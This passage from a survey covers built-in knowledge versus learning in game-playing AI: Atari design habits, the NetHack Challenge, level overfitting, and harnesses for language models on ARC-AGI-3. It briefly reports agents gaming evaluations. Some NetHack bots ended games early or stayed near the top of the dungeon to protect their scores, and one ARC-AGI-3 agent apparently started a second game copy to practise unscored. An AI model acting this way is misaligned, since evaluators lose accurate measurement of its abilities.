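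In a small test problem with nine positions in a row, the best fixed discounts were between 0.5 and 0.9. The adaptive agent started too high, at 0.95, but learned to lower its discount and did about as well as the best fixed value. On Atari, the learned discounts differed greatly between games. The agent's time horizon, defined as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount, rose to at least nearly 1,000 steps in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, but shrank during training in Surround and Double Dunk.

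The third habit is to repeat every action four times. The adaptive agent chooses both an action and how many times to repeat it, up to six, and learns both choices from the rewards.

The number of repeats also changes how much game time a given discount covers. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 decisions. At Atari's 60 frames per second, that is about 6.7 seconds of play with four repeats but 1.7 seconds with none. Hessel and colleagues point out that changing either setting by hand means retuning the other, which makes manual tuning laborious.

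The fourth habit is standard screen processing. The adaptive agent instead receives single frames in full colour and at full resolution. Its network includes a memory, so it can learn what to retain from earlier frames.

### The results on Atari

Hessel and colleagues trained agents separately on each of 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game. They started from the fully adaptive agent and replaced one adaptive component at a time with its built-in version. For every component except the screen processing, they also tried an agent with neither version.

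| Component | Adaptive version compared with the Atari habit | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Clearly worse | Very poor |
| Discount | Slightly better | Very poor |
| Action repeats | Almost as good | Stopped improving earlier |
| Screen processing | Better | Not tested |

Only reward clipping kept a clear advantage. Hessel and colleagues suggest that it does more than limit the size of rewards. Collecting rewards often may be a good way to play many Atari games, and if so, clipping builds in useful knowledge about Atari. Clipping did not suit every game, though. In Centipede, for example, agents with clipped rewards got stuck in a poor way of playing, and PopArt scored much higher.

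These comparisons don't involve held-out games. The researchers had already chosen the learning rate and other basic settings for an ordinary agent on Atari, though they tried only a few values. The experiment shows that most of the habits were unnecessary on Atari, but it provides little evidence about whether they do harm elsewhere.

### The results on 28 control tasks

The researchers tested this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physical tasks. They compared an agent with all four adaptive components to one with all the usual Atari design choices. They did not retune either agent. They only removed the image-processing layers, since the agents now received lists of measurements, and switched the output to continuous values.

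The adaptive agent did much better on average than the other agent over the 28 tasks. It did at least as well in all ten tasks where the two differed most, and was rarely worse in the rest. Its average was also higher than that of an agent other researchers had tuned specifically for this collection, although that agent did better in a few tasks.

This is good evidence that the usual Atari package is a poor choice for these control tasks. It doesn't show which part of the package made the difference, because the researchers replaced all of it at once. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 can't have mattered, because rewards in the Control Suite always lie between 0 and 1, though PopArt may still have helped by rescaling the returns. Shrinking the picture and removing its colour can't have mattered either, because there were no pictures.

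The fixed discount and repeating each action four times are more plausible causes. The discount gives later rewards less weight, but the researchers judged the agents by undiscounted rewards. A simulated body may also need correcting more often than every four steps. The adaptive agent's memory might have helped too, though in all but one task the current measurements contain everything the agent needs to know. Restoring the built-in choices one at a time, as the researchers did on Atari, would have separated these effects.

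The two experiments also compare different pairs of agents. On Atari, each rival had one habit and three adaptive components, while on the control tasks the rival had all the habits. So the results cannot show whether the complete package of habits had an advantage on Atari, or how much of any advantage disappeared on the new tasks.

### What has changed since 2019

Some designers now aim for a single configuration that works across many domains. DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) is a prominent example. Using one configuration rules out tuning for each game, but it is a held-out test only if some of the domains played no part in choosing the configuration.

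Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes that Atari researchers have become less likely to tune on one set of games and test on another, and that most now report results on a single set. Many use only some of the available games to save computing time, and they choose different ones.

The choice of games can decide which method wins. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved successor, on several subsets of games, with five runs per game. Their ranking changed dramatically with the subset. A designer who develops on one subset could therefore reject a method that would win on another.

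Small decisions about the environment matter too. Castro varied how many frames DQN skips and how many it sees together, and both had a large effect on its scores in five games. Ending a training game when the agent loses a life could also change the scores considerably. Two widely used software libraries do this by default and two do not, so researchers may build in this piece of game knowledge without noticing.

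Tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Castro recalls that a new method called SimPLe was reported to beat Rainbow when both had only about two hours of play to learn from. But that comparison used Rainbow settings made for a different amount of training. When other researchers tuned Rainbow for such short training, it clearly outperformed SimPLe.

All of Castro's own experiments use Atari games. They show that results are sensitive to settings and to the choice of games, but they do not measure how well anything carries over to other domains. He does not want researchers to abandon Atari, because its games are varied and professional designers made them for people to enjoy rather than to test learning algorithms. He recommends that researchers name their tuning and test games, keep the two sets separate where possible, and compare methods only on the test games. He also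 wants them to report results for each game, since an average can hide games in which a method fails completely, as DISCO did in Enduro.

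## Can hand-written rules beat learned agents on unseen levels of one game?

Hand-written rules can beat learned agents on unseen levels of one game. The clearest case is the 2021 NetHack Challenge, where the best rule-based program's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. A new level is the shortest of the distances described earlier, and correct rules about the game stay correct because the game doesn't change. In September 2026 a language model won a full game of NetHack, which no entry of either kind had done in the challenge. It is less clear whether language models also do better than the best 2021 program in an average game.

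### Why every dungeon is new

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s that draws its map with text characters. The player has to descend about 50 levels, find an amulet and carry it back out, which can take hundreds of thousands of actions. A character who dies stays dead, and each new game generates a new dungeon, so a program can't memorise a route the way the Brute did on Atari.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest open to both hand-written and trained programs. The organisers changed the starting character from game to game, so a program that did well as a Samurai also had to play as a Tourist, which is much harder.

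However, each of NetHack's hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects behaves the same way in every dungeon. Players have documented them thoroughly on a wiki, and anyone can read the source code.

### What AutoAscend knows

The winner, AutoAscend, has no neural network. One part of the program reads the screen and keeps track of the map of every level visited, the items there, the age of corpses, and which monsters are peaceful. The other part decides what to do.

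AutoAscend uses hand-written "strategies", each of which handles one kind of behaviour and usually takes many keystrokes. A behaviour tree selects a strategy based on the current state of the game and lets a more urgent one interrupt it. For example, if AutoAscend notices a monster while exploring, it stops exploring and fights. If it is then badly hurt, it interrupts the combat for emergency healing.

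In a fight, AutoAscend considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, which makes 32. It can also wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that keeps many weaker monsters away. A hand-written formula scores each action, and AutoAscend takes the highest-scoring one. The designers took the damage calculations from the game's code and the wiki.

Golovin's battle mode looks crude compared with AutoAscend's rules for fighting. AutoAscend starts fighting when it sees a monster, whereas Golovin starts when it happens to pick an attacking command. AutoAscend can also stop fighting, and its rules include exceptions, such as not hitting a floating eye, a monster that paralyses anyone who hits it.

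Food has three rules:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the floor until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat rations from the inventory.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The designers found that these rules made a significant difference, especially for characters who are poor fighters.

Some of AutoAscend's knowledge is about things that vary between games. NetHack shuffles the appearance of many items, so a wand that looks the same in two games may do different things. AutoAscend narrows down what an item is from its price in a shop, from what happens when it engraves with a wand, and by ruling out items it has already identified. These methods still work in a new game, where a fixed list of appearances would be wrong.

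### The scores, and what they measure

The contest ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. No entry won a game, so median score decided the ranking. Each submission played 4,096 games in the final test, so a large lead is unlikely to be due to lucky dungeons.

Rule-based programs took the top three places overall. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, and the best neural entry, RAPH, had a little over a third of that. Even so, the neural entries' median was nearly five times that of the 2020 baseline.

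RAPH was itself mostly rules. Hand-written code chose which skill to use, navigated the dungeon and managed food and items. A neural network took control only when a monster was near, and it used features designed by people. The entry from Kakao Brain, a Korean company, was closer to pure learning, but its designers also built in knowledge by training separate networks for five of the harder roles, with rewards adapted to each. They trained every network for 10 billion steps.

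All the programs in the contest had some built-in knowledge of the game, and those with the most did best. Hambro and colleagues attribute this partly to how easily a programmer can write down a plan such as "find Minetown" (a town in a side branch of the dungeon). A learning agent has to discover the same plan from occasional rewards, and there was no obvious way to give it the contents of a wiki.

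Overfitting probably doesn't explain why the neural entries failed, because they were weak in their training dungeons as well as in the test dungeons. A learner can practise in as many newly generated dungeons as its computing budget allows, so the two sets are of the same kind.

The score was also a poor guide to progress. Some entries ended a game early once they had enough points, to save evaluation time, and some kept weak characters near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. RAPH showed signs of both behaviours. Such rules fit the evaluation rather than the target, which was to win the game.

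Based on the NetHack wiki, the organisers judged AutoAscend's score of 5,300 to be only slightly above beginner level. Winning human games average about 7 million points. AutoAscend's results also depended heavily on the character. For example, one in twenty of its Valkyries, a strong fighting role, scored more than 30,000. Its food rules had limits, because about a third of its games ended while the character had fainted from hunger.

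### What makes the knowledge last, and what makes it useless elsewhere

The rule about floating eyes applies in nearly every NetHack dungeon, so its p in the earlier break-even formula is close to 1. The designers knew the game, so they could write this rule without seeing the dungeons in the final test.

The same rule is useless in Zork or Breakout. AutoAscend couldn't play either game, because it reads NetHack's screen and sends NetHack's keystrokes. If someone rewrote that layer, most of the remaining rules would still be specific to NetHack, such as the one for dipping a long sword in a fountain to get Excalibur. A rewritten version might keep the general plan of exploring until something dangerous appears, fighting it, and healing when badly hurt.

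Knowledge can also become outdated within NetHack. Earlier bots often made progress by exploiting bugs that the developers then removed. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes a bot called SWAGGINZZZ, which won a game in 2019 by predicting and manipulating the game's random numbers. The developers quickly closed that loophole, so its p fell from high in one version of the game to zero in the next.

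### Learners that saw only two levels

Learned agents overfit badly when they train on a few levels. The 2018 learning track of the General Video Game AI contest tested this on three small arcade-style games, each with two practice levels and three hidden ones.

The contest received only two entries, both from one team. They ranked above the organisers' random agent on the contest's points system. However, *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) also reports raw scores, which total 5 for the winner, −2 for the runner-up and 6.5 for the random agent over the nine hidden levels. These totals are a crude measure because the games score differently, but they give no sign that either entry had learned anything useful.

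One of the organisers' sample agents, a DQN of the kind that had done well on Atari, scored 61.5 on one hidden level of the first game but −1 and 0.3 on the other two. The level it did well on closely resembled a practice level. Another sample agent, a planning program that could simulate the game's future states, scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same three levels, so at least one of the two levels where DQN did badly was playable.

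Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, studied the problem more carefully. They used four games from the same collection, each with five levels, and trained agents on one or two levels of each game for 50 million frames. Their main method was A2C, in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another estimates how well the game is going. They tested the agents on all five levels with no further training. The percentages below are averages calculated from their plain A2C results.

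| Game | Training levels | Wins on training levels | Wins on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | First and second | 97% | 8% |
| Missile Command | First and second | 100% | 1% |
| Zelda | First and fifth | 74% | 0% |
| Seaquest | First and second | 85% | 32% |
| Seaquest | First and fourth | 100% | 100% |

The Missile Command figure leaves out the fifth level, which can't be lost because it has more cities than missiles. Nothing in the game is random, and Balla and colleagues concluded that the agents had memorised a sequence of moves. A hand-written rule such as "fly to the nearest missile and shoot it" wouldn't be perfect, but it could be used unchanged on every level.

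The two Seaquest rows differ only in one training level. The player commands a submarine and earns 1,000 points for bringing up four divers at once. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, so agents that practised there could learn that collecting them was worthwhile, and they kept doing it on other levels. The perfect score leaves out one of the three training runs, which failed, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of training levels can matter as much as their number.

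More variety in the training levels did not always help. In Zelda, where the player has to take a key to a door, the second level has three types of enemy that move at different speeds. Agents trained on the first and second levels together won almost no games, even on those two levels.

### How many levels are enough?

Two levels is a very small sample, and one remedy is to generate more. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are all generated by a program. The agent has to reach a coin in each level. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels shrank as the sets grew, but agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even at 16,000.

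In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games, using up to 100,000 training levels. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training and unseen levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. The variety apparently made these games easier to learn, unlike in Zelda, where agents had only two training levels.

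These numbers help explain why rules had such an advantage. A learner needs thousands of levels to find out which features of a level are accidental, whereas a programmer usually knows already and can leave them out of the rules. This part of the advantage disappears when a program can generate unlimited levels. NetHack does generate unlimited levels, but rules still won there because the hard part was learning to play at all.

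### Language models in NetHack

Language models have been trained on much of what AutoAscend's designers read about NetHack, including the wiki. They can still use this knowledge in a new dungeon, even though they can't have memorized the map.

At first this was of little use. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six game environments, of which NetHack was the hardest. Instead of the game's own score, it used a progression measure from 0 to 100%. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this measure is how often human games ended in victory after reaching the agent's deepest dungeon level and highest experience level. The best model of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5%. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked.

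Hand-written code might help a model that knows what to do but can't do it reliably. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* by writing 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and escaping in an emergency. These resemble AutoAscend's strategies, except that a language model decides which to use. They compared models that had only the skills with models that had only single commands, keeping the game settings and observation format the same.

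Averaged over 14 models, the skills raised progression from 0.69% to 1.98%. GPT-5's progression rose from 1.78% to 4.64%, and it reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games instead of 3%. The built-in knowledge of NetHack clearly helped in new dungeons, but some of the gain may have come from the models making fewer decisions. Each skill combines many keystrokes into one decision, which gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake.

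The same skills worked in MiniHack, a set of small custom tasks built on NetHack. GPT-5's success rate rose by an average of 55 percentage points over seven tasks, though the researchers had to add a few skills for things like crossing lava. MiniHack has the same monsters, items and commands as NetHack, so the two are very similar.

Even with the skills, GPT-5 appears to be well behind AutoAscend. Its average score was 1,279, while AutoAscend's median was 5,300. The two programs played under different settings, but the comparison probably favors GPT-5, because a few very good games raise an average much more than a median.

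Stronger models have made more progress with less help. GPT-6 Astra's best game on the BALROG leaderboard reached 20.6%. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 ordinary programming tools and a complete log of its own actions, but no NetHack skills, and its best first attempt reached 25.7%. They also let agents play five games in a row and keep the log. The best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. However, all five games started from the same random seed, so the later games don't test agents on unseen levels.

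*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and in 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. He had spent months building a NetHack harness by hand and had expected a win to come from perfecting one, but Astra wrote the entire harness for this run itself, including helper code for the tedious parts. Astra played open-book and could consult the game's source code.

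Astra also used game knowledge in this win. It had the wiki from pretraining and the source code to read, and it put some of that knowledge into code, as AutoAscend's designers had, but no person had to choose the rules.

### Do language models still trail rule-based programs?

Hand-written rules no longer beat learned agents when their best games are compared. In 2022, Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had won NetHack 3.6.6, then the latest version. Astra has since won on 3.6.7. Ryan and colleagues count two earlier bot wins, both on an older version.

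Astra's win doesn't show how well it would do in an average game. It played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest roles, while AutoAscend's median covers thousands of games with every kind of character. Ryan and colleagues consider all the wins so far, by both bots and language models, to be narrow ones that needed lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. Their company, Antithesis, makes a software-testing tool that can find a winning path in nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons within five minutes. But the tool can try another path when the character dies, so its problem is easier than that of an agent with one life.

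The published figures don't settle the question, because they use different measures. The 2021 contest reported game scores, BALROG reports progression, and Fox and colleagues compare their agents only with other language-model agents. Running AutoAscend and a current model on the same few hundred new dungeons, with the same mix of characters, would give a direct answer. AutoAscend would be cheap to run, but the model might not be, since even the much shorter games in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment cost an average of $4.35 each when models chose every command themselves.

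## Do harnesses built around language models carry over to hidden games?

General memory features have carried over to hidden games, but the evidence on harnesses built for particular games is mixed. On hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. A harness that researchers built for three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one new game but left it at 0% on another. Most of the scores near 100% that developers report for their own harnesses come from public games, so they are weak evidence about hidden ones.

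### Games without instructions

In each *ARC-AGI-3* game, the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The official prompt tells a language model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. They allowed basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore can't use beliefs such as "keys open doors", which helped people in the key-and-door game. The rules can still be elaborate. Fox and colleagues describe one game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan so that the ghosts hold switches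 open.

The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and the other half are fully private and used for its contest.

### How the score works

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with a person who is also new to the game. For a completed level, if the human baseline is h actions and the agent took a, the level score is

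S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a game with n levels has the score

(S₁ + 2S₂ + … + nSₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

with zero for every level the agent did not complete. An agent that completes the first two of six levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or about 14%. A further cap stops agents from using very fast early levels to make up for later ones they never completed.

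In official tests, an agent must stop if it uses five times the human baseline on a level. The Foundation considers this limit's effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that pace is worth only 4%. But an agent that is stopped also cannot reach the later levels, which carry the most weight.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it. An earlier version used the second-best player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a score. A score of 100% is well above typical human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and the Foundation required only that at least two of the ten people finish each game.

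When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games with no special harness.

### Three games for development, twenty-two for testing

Before the launch, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A harness from Duke University let the model search its past actions by running Python code. In Symbolica's harness, Arcgentica, a top-level model never played directly but gave tasks to other copies of the model, which returned short summaries. Both harnesses solved all three games, and the Duke harness needed about as many actions as people did.

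The organisers then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. They kept the language model the same. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The organisers concluded that the performance of such harnesses "does not translate to unseen environments".

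The researchers developed the Duke harness on three games. When it was tested on two others, it turned a complete failure into near-perfect play in one and made no difference in the other. These two results aren't enough to show that the harness overfitted, because neither measures its gain on the development games. To show that, the organisers would have to compare its average gain on those three games with its average gain on the other 22.

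BP35 is also unusually hard. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 on the 25 public games in eight configurations. It averaged above 30% across the games in every configuration, but scored less than 10% on BP35 in seven of the eight. A harness could therefore easily fail on BP35 without having overfitted.

Overall scores on the public set give a better idea of how much of the benefit carried over. Symbolica reported a score for Arcgentica on the benchmark's first day, when there had been little time to adapt it to the new games. Fox and colleagues recalculated it as 39.0% under the current scoring rules. Even if Arcgentica scored 100% on all three development games, it must have averaged about 31% on the other 22. The Duke team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 50.2%, which implies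 at least 43% on the other 22. That entry may be a later version of the harness, and the leaderboard doesn't list the model. But models scored less than 1% without a harness, far below both figures, so a good deal of the benefit apparently carried over.

Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on the hidden games because the Foundation publishes only overall averages for them. It publishes results for individual games only for the public set, according to Stanford's AIMS Lab, which collects results on *ARC-AGI-3*.

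### Two kinds of overfitting

The Foundation distinguishes two ways for a system to score well on ARC-AGI-3 without being generally capable. One is task-specific overfitting, in which people build or train an agent with knowledge of the public games and then test it on the same games. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a program that replays recorded human actions from the public games and would be useless in any other game. The Foundation says the program scores 100% on every public game, though the community leaderboard now lists it at 95.3%.

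Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Developers could train a model on thousands of generated games that resemble them, or write a harness that contains strategies for this kind of game. Even choosing which tools to give the agent can count as overfitting.

Hidden games expose only the first kind. The second kind, such as the advice to "try each key once and see what moves", would help in hidden games as much as in public ones, because they all have the same format. The Foundation therefore keeps games secret and also excludes harnesses made for the benchmark from its official leaderboard. Its organisers test models that, as far as they can tell, nobody has specially prepared.

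Preparation is hard to detect when it happens inside a model. The organisers once gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark as a grid of numbers. The prompt did not mention the benchmark or its colour code, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches that code.

People also disagree about which harnesses are specific to one benchmark. In the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet called Arcgentica "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" because of its prompts, while a commenter relayed its makers' view that it wasn't. Whether a harness is specific matters less for its score on hidden games than for what people conclude from that score. A harness full of advice about grid puzzles may do well on hidden grid puzzles but not help in NetHack.

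### Models that mistook new games for old ones

Without a harness, models often applied the wrong knowledge themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing public games. Both had scored under 0.5% on the semi-private set.

A common failure was to mistake an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, in which the player has to work out combinations of keys, for the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted actions testing that idea. In the earlier break-even formula, this pretraining knowledge has a low p, because it seldom fits games designed to resemble nothing else, and a high c, because it uses up actions when it doesn't fit.

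More often, a model identified what an action did but not what that meant for the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out early that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

A model could also win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model still used the same theory and never recovered.

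### Letting the model keep its reasoning

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol under the official harness and reports that some of this confusion came from the test program.

Before each action, the model writes private reasoning, which may include a theory of the game and a plan for the next ten moves. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could then see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again why it had made those moves.

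The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 40 screens. A model that had learned a rule on the first level could therefore lose the evidence for it by the third level.

OpenAI changed two features, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can continue a plan instead of making a new one. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, so the model loses detail but keeps the main lessons. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and neither contains information about games.

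Together the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, and this was not a held-out test.

The ARC Prize Foundation later provided the held-out test with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two conditions on the semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

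| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The widely reported rise from 62.7% to 99.9% compares the best result in each column, at different levels of effort. At each effort level, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points and lowered the cost. Under its ARC Prize testing policy, the Foundation runs each test once, so small differences within a column mean little, but the difference between the columns is too large to plausibly be luck.

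With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing AI from people even after models could finish the games.

Astra was also a much better model than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 7.8% and Astra's was 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although only Astra had the adapter.

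Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter to reach 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard harness. Smaller models scored much lower, with 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.81% for the latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

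### Which harness is fair?

The Foundation defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same simple interface. If each company supplied its own harness, a high score might reflect the company's engineering more than its model. The Foundation also argues that a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

OpenAI replies that no interface is neutral. It says its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions that never occur in real use. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether the Foundation had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features such as keeping earlier reasoning.

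Chollet's distinction would allow OpenAI's settings. Noqta reports that he would ban harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

The adapter is the more informative condition for measuring built-in game knowledge. It adds no information about the games, and it lets the model remember why it made its last move, as a human player would. The Standard harness instead measures how well a model chooses what to write down when it will lose everything else.

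The blogger momom2 objected to the ban on harnesses for another reason. They expected the benchmark to become easy as soon as companies trained models to build their own harness at the start of any task. Several teams have since tested versions of this idea.

### Harnesses that agents write while they play

After building the Duke harness, Fox and colleagues built PRO-LONG, the logging harness they also tried in NetHack. It saves every screen, action and result to a text file, which the agent can search and analyse with its own programs. The prompt is only about 30 lines long and has no instruction to build a model of the game.

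Agents often wrote programs to predict the effects of their moves anyway. In a public maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote one, added new rules as later levels introduced them, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 actions. With the log, it scored 100% in all five runs, while the same coding agent averaged 34.2% without it.

On all 25 public games, the log raised scores by an average of 18 points across the models tested. It helped most in games where the current screen doesn't show everything the player needs to know, and hardly at all where it does. An ablation with GPT-5.5 shows which tools mattered:

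| Tools the agent could use with the log | Score on public games (%) |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1 |
| Also text search | 27.2 |
| Also Python | 38.3 |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2 |

Python made the largest difference. Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with an earlier harness by Rodionov, which used a prompt of about 600 lines instructing the agent to write a simulator of each game. That harness scored 45.1%, so the extra instructions and helper programs may have added about 4 points, which is close to the margin of error for PRO-LONG's average.

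The Foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG. In the public game tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. When it met guards, it added a second program for combat. It also added a third to predict where patrols would move and a fourth to compare those predictions with what happened. AutoAscend's designers wrote similar tools for NetHack, but they could draw on years of other people's knowledge. Astra wrote each tool after meeting the problem it addressed, so the tools could not overfit to earlier games.

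### Does an agent need to be told to model the game?

Rodionov's July 2026 study tested whether instructions to write a simulator help. He compared four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games. The first had to keep a written description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain a working simulator. The third received regular prompts to simplify that simulator, and the fourth also had to check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly. All four could write and run code at any time.

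| Model and reasoning effort | Text only (%) | Simulator (%) | Plus simplifying (%) | Plus checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring only a simulator lowered the score in three of the four rows. The full set of requirements always scored highest, though sometimes by less than a point, and it used about two to three times as many resources as the text-only version. Each figure comes from a single run of each game, and runs can differ greatly. In one game, the fourth version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort but 100% with the weaker GPT-5.4 at the same effort.

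Improving the model raised scores more than improving the harness did. The average score across the four harness versions rose from 34% in the first row to 73% in the last, while the versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only version completed every public level and scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the version with all the requirements. On the same games, OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model with its two memory settings and 13.3% without them. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from being able to run code. But Rodionov also allowed up to 1,500 actions per level, so his agents could continue after a slow level where the official limit would have stopped them.

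Rodionov limits his conclusions to the public games, because GPT-5.6 Sol was released after them and its training data may have included information about them. He also had to keep the agents from finding information during play. In early experiments, his test program exposed enough for an agent to identify the game it was playing. One agent also appeared to have started a second copy of the game to practise without using up scored actions. He then hid the games' names, blocked web searches and prevented second copies.

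### Scores near 100% on public games

Several developers have reported almost perfect scores with harnesses of this kind. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a version of PRO-LONG running on Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Since there were 25 games, this was the public set. Strands compares the result with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but that score comes from semi-private games, so the difference reflects both the harness and the change of games. Two community entries, Tycho and Retrodict, have self-reported scores of 100.0% and 99.9%, also on public games.

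Some of these scores also count only the better of two attempts at each game. Fox and colleagues' best result with Claude Fable 5 was 97.4% by this method, compared with 94.6% for a single attempt. The effect is larger for weaker agents. GPT-5.5 in PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% per attempt but 60.1% when only the best of five counted, a gain of about 19 points that came entirely from selection.

Subtracting a hidden score from a public one wouldn't reliably measure overfitting either, because it is unclear which set is harder. In April 2026 the Foundation described the public games as easier than the hidden ones. In its current testing policy, it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Yet under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, 13.3% compared with 7.8%.

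### From Pokémon to unfamiliar puzzles

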